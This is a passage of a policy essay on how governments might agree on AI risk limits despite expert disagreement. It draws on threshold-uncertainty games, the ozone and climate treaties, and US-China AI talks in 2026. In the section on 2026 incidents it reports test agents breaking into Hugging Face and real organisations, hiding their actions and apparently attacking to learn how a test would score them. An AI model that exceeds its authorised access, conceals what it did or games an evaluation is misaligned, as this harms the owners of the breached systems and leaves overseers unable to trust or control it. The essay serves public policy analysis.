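Governments also consider what they could gain by moving faster than their rivals. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, notes that many leaders expect any power that falls behind in AI to lose influence. Vladimir Putin has predicted that whichever power leads in AI will eventually dominate the global order. If a government expects to gain 8 units by racing ahead, signing a treaty means giving up 8.5 units instead of 0.5. The break-even probability rises from 1 to 17 per cent, and the sceptical government no longer signs.

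Distrust also raises the break-even probability. Suppose the risk falls only if both sides comply, and each thinks there is a one in four chance that the other will. The treaty's expected benefit then falls to a quarter of what it would be if compliance were certain, so at a cost of 0.5 the break-even probability rises to 4 per cent. This calculation leaves out the harm to a state that complies while the other cheats, which could be much greater than the cost of the treaty.

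A government may also worry about how it would fare if the agreement later collapsed. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, used game theory to show that uncertainty of this kind hinders deep cooperation. A country that closed its leading AI laboratories might be unable to catch up again, and its rivals could then demand more from it.

Another problem is that paying reluctant governments rewards reluctance. A government that privately puts the risk at 20 per cent has a reason to claim 2 per cent if the claim would earn it money, a later deadline or a smaller share of the cuts. Nobody can check what it really believes, and wide disagreement among experts makes the pretence easier because the government can always find a respected scientist to quote. Expert disagreement can therefore obstruct a treaty even when governments privately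 agree about the danger.

### Poker chips and an unknown threshold

The break-even model assumes that governments know how much of the risk their restraint would remove. Often they don't know how much restraint is needed to prevent a catastrophe, a problem called threshold uncertainty. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg compared this with uncertainty about the size of the loss.

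In an experiment, 400 students played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy chips for a common pool, and everyone in the group lost money if the pool fell short of a threshold. Groups cooperated well whether they knew that the loss would be €15 or knew only that it would be between €10 and €20. When the players did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then investigated how much threshold uncertainty it takes to cause this. They recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and ran five versions of the game, each with ten groups of ten. The rules were as follows:

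- Each player had €11 to spend. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each, and the next ten cost €1 each.
- Every chip in the pool earned each of the ten players 5 cents, whoever had bought it.
- If the pool held fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15.
- Each player also received €20 that could not buy chips, so that nobody went home owing money.

The players first made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of what they would contribute. They then chose their actual contributions, once. Afterwards a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold from the range the players had been told.

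When the threshold is known to be 150, every player is better off if all cooperate. Leaving aside the extra €20, each player ends with €12.50 if everyone buys 15 chips, and loses €4 if nobody buys any.

With an uncertain threshold, each player has a temptation to hold back. Suppose a group is about to reach the top of the range, where it would be completely safe. A player who leaves out one €1 chip saves 95 cents, after giving up the 5 cents that the chip would have earned. But the group's chance of losing €15 each goes up by one divided by the width of the range. Buying the last chip is therefore worthwhile only if:

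€15 / width of the range ≥ €0.95

This holds for ranges up to about 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed for narrower ranges and fail for wider ones.

| Threshold | Width | Value of the last chip to its buyer | Result in ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | €15 | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | €1.50 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
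| 140–160 | 20 | €0.75 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | €0.50 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | €0.15 | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

The results changed sharply between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as the theory predicted. The groups facing the widest range still had a strong common interest in cooperating, because each player would have finished €10 better off if everyone had bought all 20 chips than if everyone had bought only the ten cheap ones. But any player could gain 80 cents on average by leaving out one expensive chip, and only two of the 100 players bought all 20.

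In theory, uncertainty about the size of the loss matters little because a player can respond to the average, which is €15 for a loss between €10 and €20. The average matters a great deal, because if the loss were €150, the dividing line would move to about 158 chips and cooperation would be stable even for the widest range.

### Which kind of uncertainty AI presents

AI presents both kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knows how bad a loss of control would be, how much restraint would prevent one, or whether that restraint should be a limit on computing power, a limit on what systems can do, or more safety work before each release. If there is a dangerous line, governments are probably in the position of the students who faced the widest range.

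Governments also face a dispute that the students did not, because AI experts disagree about the odds and some doubt that there is any threshold to cross. All the players in a group saw the same range and knew that the wheel was fair, so they shared the same uncertainty. When the threshold is vague, a government that expects a small loss has less reason to contribute than one that expects a large loss. The finding that uncertainty about the loss does little harm to cooperation therefore doesn't show that disagreement about it does little harm.

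The players' chips were also added together, so one player could make up for another's shortfall. With AI, a single developer that crosses the line might cause a disaster whatever everyone else does. This makes one cheat more dangerous, but it also means an agreement could begin with the few countries able to build the most advanced systems.

The games are good evidence about incentives, because cooperation broke down where the calculation predicted it would. They are much weaker evidence about how likely governments are to reach a treaty. The students were anonymous, had equal resources, made one decision and could not punish anybody. Governments deal with each other for decades and can inspect, pay and retaliate. Their leaders may also fear the destruction of their country more than a student fears losing €15 they were given.

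Better science could help if it narrowed the range enough. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes warning signals of an approaching threshold as a potential remedy. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that such signals can fail, give false alarms or arrive too late. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks uncertainty about climate thresholds would have to fall nearly to zero, and that it never will. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that thresholds this uncertain and abstract are poor triggers for action. In AI, the nearest equivalent to these warning signals is tests for dangerous abilities, but an evaluator can find that a system has an ability without knowing how close the system is to causing a catastrophe.

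Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of a threshold does not hold an agreement together, governments need some way to enforce it, such as the trade restrictions in the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

### Expert networks and shared explanations

Political scientists have offered another account of how governments reach agreement, in which experts help them to work out what their interests are. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, describes the role of epistemic communities. These are networks of experts who share four things:

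- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
- a common approach to policy.

Officials facing an unfamiliar problem turn to such experts, often only after a shock has disrupted their habits. If experts in several countries give their governments the same explanation, the governments may start to see their interests in compatible ways. The experts can also gain posts in ministries and international bodies, so their influence outlasts the crisis.

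According to Haas, governments need experts to explain how a physical or social process works and what different actions would probably do to it. He excludes guesses about the probability of particular events. By this standard, waiting for experts to agree on p(doom) is a mistake. It would be more useful for them to agree on how people could lose control of an AI system and which measures would prevent it.

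He also writes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics has tended to decide the matter. Some of the research he draws on suggests that leaders follow expert advice only when it serves aims they already have.

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), a study of American experts on nuclear arms control, describes the most relevant case for AI. In the 1950s and 1960s, physicists, economists and strategists developed the theory that missile defences could make both superpowers less safe. If one side could shield its cities, the other would build more missiles to get through, and in a crisis the shielded side might be tempted to strike first. Many senior American officers found this reasoning odd because it seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet forces.

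The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument when the American defence secretary put it to him in 1967. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. Adler argues that the American experts' ideas spread to the Soviet Union and became the basis of the treaty.

If he is right, the rivals came to share a theory that nobody could test, since no two nuclear-armed states had ever fought a nuclear war. This is encouraging for AI, where governments may have only an untested explanation to go on. But missile defences were also expensive and unreliable, so both sides gave up fairly little. That could explain the treaty even if neither side had changed its mind.

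AI experts as a whole don't fit Haas's definition. Most of those in Field's survey shared a concern about catastrophic risks, but experts disagree about what causes these risks and what counts as evidence. They are better described as at least two rival communities, each with its own explanation and policies.

Adler's study suggests that disagreement among experts need not rule out a treaty. The arms controllers belonged to different factions, united by some common ground and by opposition to other schools of thought. The list of shared positions that Narayanan and Kapoor published with the *AI 2027* team is a small example of such common ground in AI.

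In 2019 Matthijs Maas, then a doctoral fellow at the University of Copenhagen, applied the idea to military AI. He argued that organised communities of experts can bring about arms control, and that international norms can slow the spread of weapons. He was less hopeful about safety, because he expected many military systems to remain prone to "normal accidents", the failures that complex systems produce even when people operate them carefully. He therefore considered promises of meaningful human control largely inadequate.

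McNamara sees a weakness in comparing AI experts with nuclear scientists. Nuclear scientists mostly worked on government programmes, while AI experts are closer to commercial interests, and the money involved might compromise some of them. He partly credits experts for President Biden's order of October 2023, which introduced the first binding federal safety rules for AI in the United States, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The experts had influenced one administration without securing the lasting institutional position that Haas thinks influence depends on.

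### The veil of uncertainty

Knowledge can also make an agreement harder to reach, because people who don't know whether a rule will help or hurt them have a reason to choose one that is fair to everybody. In 1985, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this the veil of uncertainty.

Suppose two countries must each give up 4 units to join a treaty. The treaty will save one of them 10 units and the other 2, but nobody knows which is which. Each expects to save 6 units on average, so both sign. If scientists discover before they sign which country will save only 2, that country will refuse unless the other shares some of its gain. Better information can therefore prevent an agreement even though the danger has not changed.

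In *International Cooperation Behind the Veil of Uncertainty*, Helm (1998) examined the idea using acid rain, where governments knew their own costs and benefits only roughly. In a simple two-country model, uncertainty made cooperation easier. *The role of uncertainty and learning* explains how this can happen in climate agreements, but argues that the necessary conditions usually do not hold.

The veil theory and the theory of epistemic communities conflict less than they seem to. Haas writes about knowledge of what causes a problem, while the veil is uncertainty about who will gain from solving it. Governments could, in principle, know that a danger is real without knowing which of them it threatens most, and both theories would then predict agreement.

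The United States and China know that they lead in AI, and each can estimate how a limit on new systems would affect its position. The United States was in a similar situation in 1946, when it proposed a sequence of steps that protected its atomic monopoly. States are less able to predict whom an accident would harm, because an uncontrolled system could start in any country and spread to others. Rivals should therefore find it easier to agree on preventing accidents than on limits that would fix which of them is ahead.

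### The ozone treaties

The history of the ozone treaties is the best evidence that governments can accept costly limits before scientists agree on the size of a danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that companies put in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They proposed that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Ultraviolet light there breaks a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule, and the atom sets off two reactions:

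chlorine atom + ozone → chlorine monoxide + oxygen molecule

chlorine monoxide + oxygen atom → chlorine atom + oxygen molecule

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

Most atmospheric scientists soon accepted this mechanism, but estimates of the damage kept shifting as chemists measured the reactions again and added new ones to their models. The US National Academy of Sciences published these estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued:

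| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

The official American estimate was at its lowest when governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985. The convention committed them to do research and share information, but it did not limit CFCs. It required so little that even a government with serious doubts could sign.

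Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. No model had predicted this. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected changing winds or nitrogen compounds produced by solar activity. In August and September 1987, researchers flew instruments into the ozone hole to find out.

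Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the flights were still going on. It required industrial countries to freeze production and use of the main CFCs, and then halve both by the end of the 1990s. The first results from the aircraft, which pointed to chlorine, came out about two weeks later. An international panel confirmed in March 1988 that CFCs were the main cause.

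Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the unexplained ozone hole out of their discussions. The hole probably still influenced the Montreal agreement, perhaps by alarming the public, but governments reached that agreement before scientists had explained the hole.

The economics of the Montreal Protocol were unusually favourable. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of 3,575 billion dollars, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of 21 billion. Even if the protocol would have brought no benefit had the agency been wrong, the United States would have gained by signing as long as the chance that the agency was right exceeded about 0.6 per cent. Arguments about whether the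 ozone loss would be 3 or 16 per cent could therefore hardly change the decision.

The agency also estimated that the United States would gain $1,373 billion if it made the same cuts alone, so the country had little reason to fear that others would take advantage of its restraint. White House economists had concluded during the negotiations that the benefits far outweighed the costs.

Substitutes kept the costs down and made the treaty easier to accept, although most of them were not yet on the market. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped looking for alternatives around 1980, when the pressure for regulation eased. In 1986 it said that it could develop them in about five years if regulation created a market, as the treaty then did. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and American companies preferred an international agreement to domestic rules that would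 not bind their foreign competitors.

Nobody knew in 1987 how large a cut in CFCs would be enough. The agreed cut of one half was a compromise between the American government, which had called for cuts of up to 95 per cent, and European governments that wanted little more than a freeze. Uncertainty about the threshold did less harm than in the student games because avoiding each tonne of CFCs was worth more than it cost, wherever the threshold was.

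The negotiators also allowed for what they did not yet know by writing regular scientific reviews into the protocol and letting members deepen the agreed cuts without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 members decided to phase out the main CFCs completely by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Members also stopped buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, which made it expensive to stay outside.

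Haas's theory fits this history fairly well. Scientists shared an explanation of the cause long before they agreed on the size of the damage, and his special issue includes ozone among the cases in which experts identified specific policies. The veil of uncertainty fits less well, because governments thought they knew who would gain and reached an agreement anyway. During the talks before Vienna, each side proposed the measure it had already taken at home. The Americans wanted a ban on spray cans, and the Europeans wanted a cap on production that left their factories room to grow. Some Europeans suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes.

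### Climate change and the price of restraint

Climate change has followed almost the opposite course. The IPCC's scientists have grown steadily more confident that people are warming the planet, while emissions have kept rising:

| IPCC report | Conclusion about human influence | Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The evidence suggests a "discernible" influence | About 23 billion tonnes |
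| 2001 | People have likely caused most of the recent warming | About 26 billion tonnes |
| 2007 | Very likely | About 31 billion tonnes |
| 2013 | Extremely likely | About 35 billion tonnes |
| 2021 | It is unequivocal that people have warmed the climate | About 37 billion tonnes |

Governments have signed climate treaties throughout this period. The 1992 framework convention says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action, but it set no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, citing harm to consumers and "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. The United States left that agreement for the second time in January 2026.

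Cost explains much of the difference from ozone. Sunstein also reports an estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that Kyoto would cost the United States 325 billion dollars and bring it benefits of only 12 billion. On those figures, the costs were 27 times the benefits even if warming was certain, so greater scientific certainty would not have made the treaty worthwhile for the United States. Many economists now expect much greater damage from warming, so the estimate probably understates the benefits of cutting emissions. But each country would still have borne the whole cost of its own cuts while most of the benefit went to others.

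Threshold uncertainty may also be part of the explanation. Scientists agree that people cause warming but not on where the worst dangers begin. The Paris Agreement has two limits, well below 2 °C and ideally 1.5 °C. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell attribute this to deep uncertainty about the threshold. The history shows that agreement about the cause of a danger is not enough for a strong treaty, but it can't show whether this uncertainty or the high cost did more to weaken the treaties.

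States also have little uncertainty about how climate policy would affect them. Oil exporters know they would lose revenue if the world stopped burning oil, and low-lying island states know that rising seas would take some of their land if it continued.

Some of the doubt about climate change was insincere. From 1989 to 2002 the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, campaigned against mandatory emissions cuts and publicly questioned the science. The group had a commercial reason to exaggerate the uncertainty. In 1995 its own advisers wrote in an internal draft that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied".

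Cheaper alternatives to fossil fuels have done some of what the treaties could not. The average cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and many countries now build them to save money. Substitutes for CFCs played a similar role, although fossil fuels are far harder to replace.

The most advanced AI has no comparable substitute. A government that limits it gives up some of its economic and military benefits, and a rival may gain them. Governments could therefore reject limits that sacrifice many of these benefits even if AI experts reached a consensus like that of climate scientists. They might accept measures that sacrifice less long before the experts agree.

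## What could an AI shock change while experts still disagree?

A shock gives everyone new evidence at the same moment, but it can leave them further apart than before. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, shows why. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

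Suppose an AI incident is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. After the incident, a worried person who had put the chance that the danger is real at 50 per cent raises it to 75 per cent, because odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1. A sceptic who had put it at 1 per cent raises it to about 3 per cent, because odds of 1 to 99 become 3 to 99. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 49 percentage points to 72.

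More incidents of the same strength would close the gap eventually:

| Incidents so far | Sceptic's estimate | Worried person's estimate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 49 |
| 1 | 3% | 75% | 72 |
| 2 | 8% | 90% | 82 |
| 3 | 21% | 96% | 75 |
| 4 | 45% | 99% | 54 |
| 5 | 71% | 99.6% | 29 |

After four incidents, the two remain further apart than when they started. Even this assumes that the incidents are independent, and five breaches with a single cause are little better evidence than one.

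A wider gap between estimates of the danger doesn't have to make a treaty harder to reach, though. If a treaty is worth signing for any government that puts the danger at 2 per cent or more, one incident that raises a sceptical government's estimate to that level is enough to give it reason to sign.

A more serious obstacle is that people disagree about how much an incident proves. A sceptic may blame a faulty test set-up that would have caused the incident whether or not AI is dangerous. The ratio in the formula is then 1, so the sceptic has no reason to change their estimate. Blaming the set-up only in part has much the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident has a 6 per cent chance of happening if the danger is real and a 2 per cent chance if it isn't, and that sloppy testing adds 20 percentage points to both. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.2, and a sceptic who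 put the probability of danger at 1 per cent raises it to about 1.2 per cent.

An incident may also be evidence about only one part of the danger. A sceptic might see a 10 per cent chance that AI systems will escape control and a 1 per cent chance that nobody could then stop them, for an overall risk of 0.1 per cent. If an incident proved beyond doubt that systems do escape control, the sceptic's estimate of the overall risk would rise only to 1 per cent.

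### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test that prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking. Nearly 700 agents built on those models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test would score them.

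At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured, Anadolu Agency reported. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The reported harm in each case was unauthorised access to other people's computers, not death or physical damage.

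People worried about AI danger can find a good deal of support here. Hundreds of agents worked together against a real company and tried to hide what they had done, and two of the leading developers failed to keep their own systems inside a test. METR's finding about the score also fits safety researchers' old worry that a system trained to succeed at a task will ignore limits its makers took for granted.

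A sceptic can answer that OpenAI's models hacked because OpenAI told them to. Anthropic itself blamed its configuration. On this reading, the incidents are ordinary security failures, and the remedy is to isolate tests properly. The agents weren't seeking power, and people found out what they had done. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of AI as a normal technology predicts small failures like these, which developers learn from.

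Both readings are reasonable. The incidents show that developers can't yet reliably contain the agents they test, but they provide little evidence about whether a system could resist a government determined to shut it down. The safety researchers in Field's survey differed most from everyone else on whether a system could do this. The set-up explanation is also weaker than it first appears, because companies will go on making mistakes, and a technology that breaks into other people's systems whenever someone configures a test badly is dangerous for that reason alone. If agents keep escaping after companies have repaired their tests, the sceptic will need another explanation.

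### Washington and Beijing start talking

The shock that did most to bring the American and Chinese governments together was not an accident, and it came before any of these disclosures. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the two sides had met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI risks, but the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Later that year the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in further talks.

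In spring 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it. Alarm in Washington and Beijing led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China in May. Experts still disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, but both governments could see that a system like Mythos might break into their banks, hospitals and state databases, and that was enough to start discussions. But one American expert told a newspaper at the time that US policymakers had almost no interest in formal talks with China on AI governance.

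The talks went ahead within months. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the first exchange took place in September during economic and trade consultations in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it. At a summit later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The main difference is that the American statement uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

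The governments left the details for later. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting would take place by November. In a speech that month, Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two sides had by then set the next exchange for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from 聯合新聞網.

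Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship allows. The United States leads in AI, but China is near enough to think it can catch up, so neither wants to stop advancing.

### American law after the attack

At home, the US government relied mostly on companies' promises. The Associated Press reported that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September covering internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, so breaking it is not illegal.

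Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most expensive systems to keep the ability to shut them down and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, with fines of up to 20 million dollars a day for defying an emergency order.

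The bill would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents inside "structured testing" and applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model. The testing exclusion has a sensible motive, since a company might test less if it had to report every test failure. But the 2026 incidents suggest that some serious accidents start in tests, and a better rule would exempt only failures that stay inside the test.

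In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. They write that it is still unclear what form any AI legislation will take.

### Calls to slow down, and Trump's refusal

In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that Trump and his allies see AI as a contest with China and so dismissed the leaders' concerns as overblown or self-serving. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, summed up Trump's position as "all gas, no brakes". Garekar thought major safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before major incidents. Her article appeared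 two months after hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, so she apparently didn't consider that attack major.

The companies' leaders tried again on 30 November. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a law that would let the US government pause development of a model too powerful to contain easily. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train later ones. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

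Amodei backed his words by delaying training of Anthropic's next model for at least six weeks. This is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because, by his account, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued during the delay, and that Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier. Amodei also supports tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back his Chinese competitors. None of this makes his argument wrong, but a Chinese official could understandably see it as the trap that Sullivan described.

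AI company employees such as Marcus Williams of OpenAI had already warned of extinction. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for an urgent pause, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

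Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the technology had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, a Polish news report, quotes him as saying they had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms. These positions are consistent if he will accept measures that require little of the United States and refuse those that would slow it down.

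Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that he has misjudged the contest. As in earlier arms races, a country that races may be overtaken or may provoke a war, but with AI it may also build something that nobody controls. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could prompt it to start. The argument is strong for anyone who takes loss of control seriously. A sceptic would dismiss that risk and see only the familiar dilemma of a rival whose intentions are hard to read. Bessent has drawn the opposite lesson from AI's dangers, arguing that an American lead is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

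### Agreements that need no shared probability

Governments that disagree about the danger can still agree on what to do in particular circumstances. Such agreements differ in what the parties must settle beforehand and what they must be able to check:

| Form of agreement | What governments must agree on | What they must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Which events to report, how soon and to whom | That nobody is hiding a serious incident |
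| Joint testing | Which tests to run and how to run them | That the tested system is the one in use, and that the results reflect its full abilities |
| Capability trigger | A measurable ability, and the limit that follows | The test results, and that developers keep testing |
| Narrow ban | A definition of the forbidden act | That nobody is doing it in secret |
| Review clause | A date, and what happens if talks then fail | Nothing beyond what the rest of the treaty requires |

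**Incident notification** would require the least from a sceptical government, because one that expects no disasters would expect to send few notifications. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic rule requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents, because otherwise its government might not learn of them. The two countries would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably some technical staff.

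The threshold for a warning would determine which incidents the channel covered. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country should trigger a warning, which would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and that threshold might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Neither threshold would cover the Australian breach if the channel were limited to harm in the United States and China.

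Victims can often detect a break-in themselves, so concealment is risky once an accident has crossed a border, but an accident inside a laboratory is much easier to hide. The channel would be most valuable in a crisis, because a country attacked by another country's escaped agents could easily mistake the accident for an act of war. A prompt call could prevent retaliation even if the two governments had never discussed the chance of extinction.

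**Joint testing** can begin without either side showing the other its models. Governments could compare methods, as Bessent proposes, or run the same tests separately and exchange the results. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That question is easier to discuss than the size of the risk, because a sceptic and a pessimist can both want to know whether a model will help a stranger attack a power grid.

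Testing each other's systems would build more trust but also reveal more. When American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, neither side had to hand over a bomb design. An AI evaluator with full access might learn how to copy or attack the model. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments could therefore run the same test and still disagree about who was ahead.

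**Capability triggers** let parties who disagree about the danger agree now on a limit that applies only if tests later find a particular ability. A sceptic who thinks the ability will never appear expects to give up almost nothing. One possible trigger is a finding that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. In the debate run by Rosenberg and colleagues, the worried group put the chance of such a finding at 25 per cent, and the risk that would follow it also at 25 per cent. The sceptics put both at 1 per cent.

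Suppose that a limit would cost each government 5 units, halve the risk, and protect against a loss of 100 units. Its value to a government is then:

expected gain = chance of trigger × (risk after trigger × ½ × 100 − 5)

worried government = 0.25 × (12.5 − 5) = a gain of about 1.9

sceptical government = 0.01 × (0.5 − 5) = a loss of about 0.05

If the limit applied at once, the sceptical government would lose nearly 5 units, using the group's final estimate of the overall risk. With a capability trigger, it expects to lose only 0.05 units, which the worried government could easily compensate for elsewhere in the deal. But if the trigger fires, the sceptical government still expects to lose 4.5 units by obeying the limit, so it will be tempted to dispute the test or leave.

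In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) lists abilities that could serve as triggers, including autonomous self-replication and cyberattacks at a set level. He notes that a determined developer could evade any existing definition, and that governments may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict. A developer could also avoid the trigger by not looking for the ability, so the agreement would have to require regular tests.

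Narrow bans work best on acts that neither side much wants to commit. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always take part in major military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Both leaders have a reason to want this however likely they think an AI catastrophe is, since neither wants a machine to start a war for him.

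So far it is only an understanding, which the two governments did not put in a written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, says the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Nobody has explained whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation, and neither side has published a way to check compliance. An outsider can't tell from a missile's flight whether a person decided to fire it, and an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation may be involved in name only. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

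The US and China remained rivals despite the agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China threatened countermeasures but promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the summit. An economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thinks Trump is less able to keep his promises now that his party has lost Congress.

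With a review clause, a sceptical government can accept a limit for a few years, expecting the next review to lift it, and a worried government can accept a weak limit, expecting the next review to tighten it. The Montreal Protocol's limits were tightened after reviews, but its members had first agreed on what was destroying the ozone layer.

### How would limits end?

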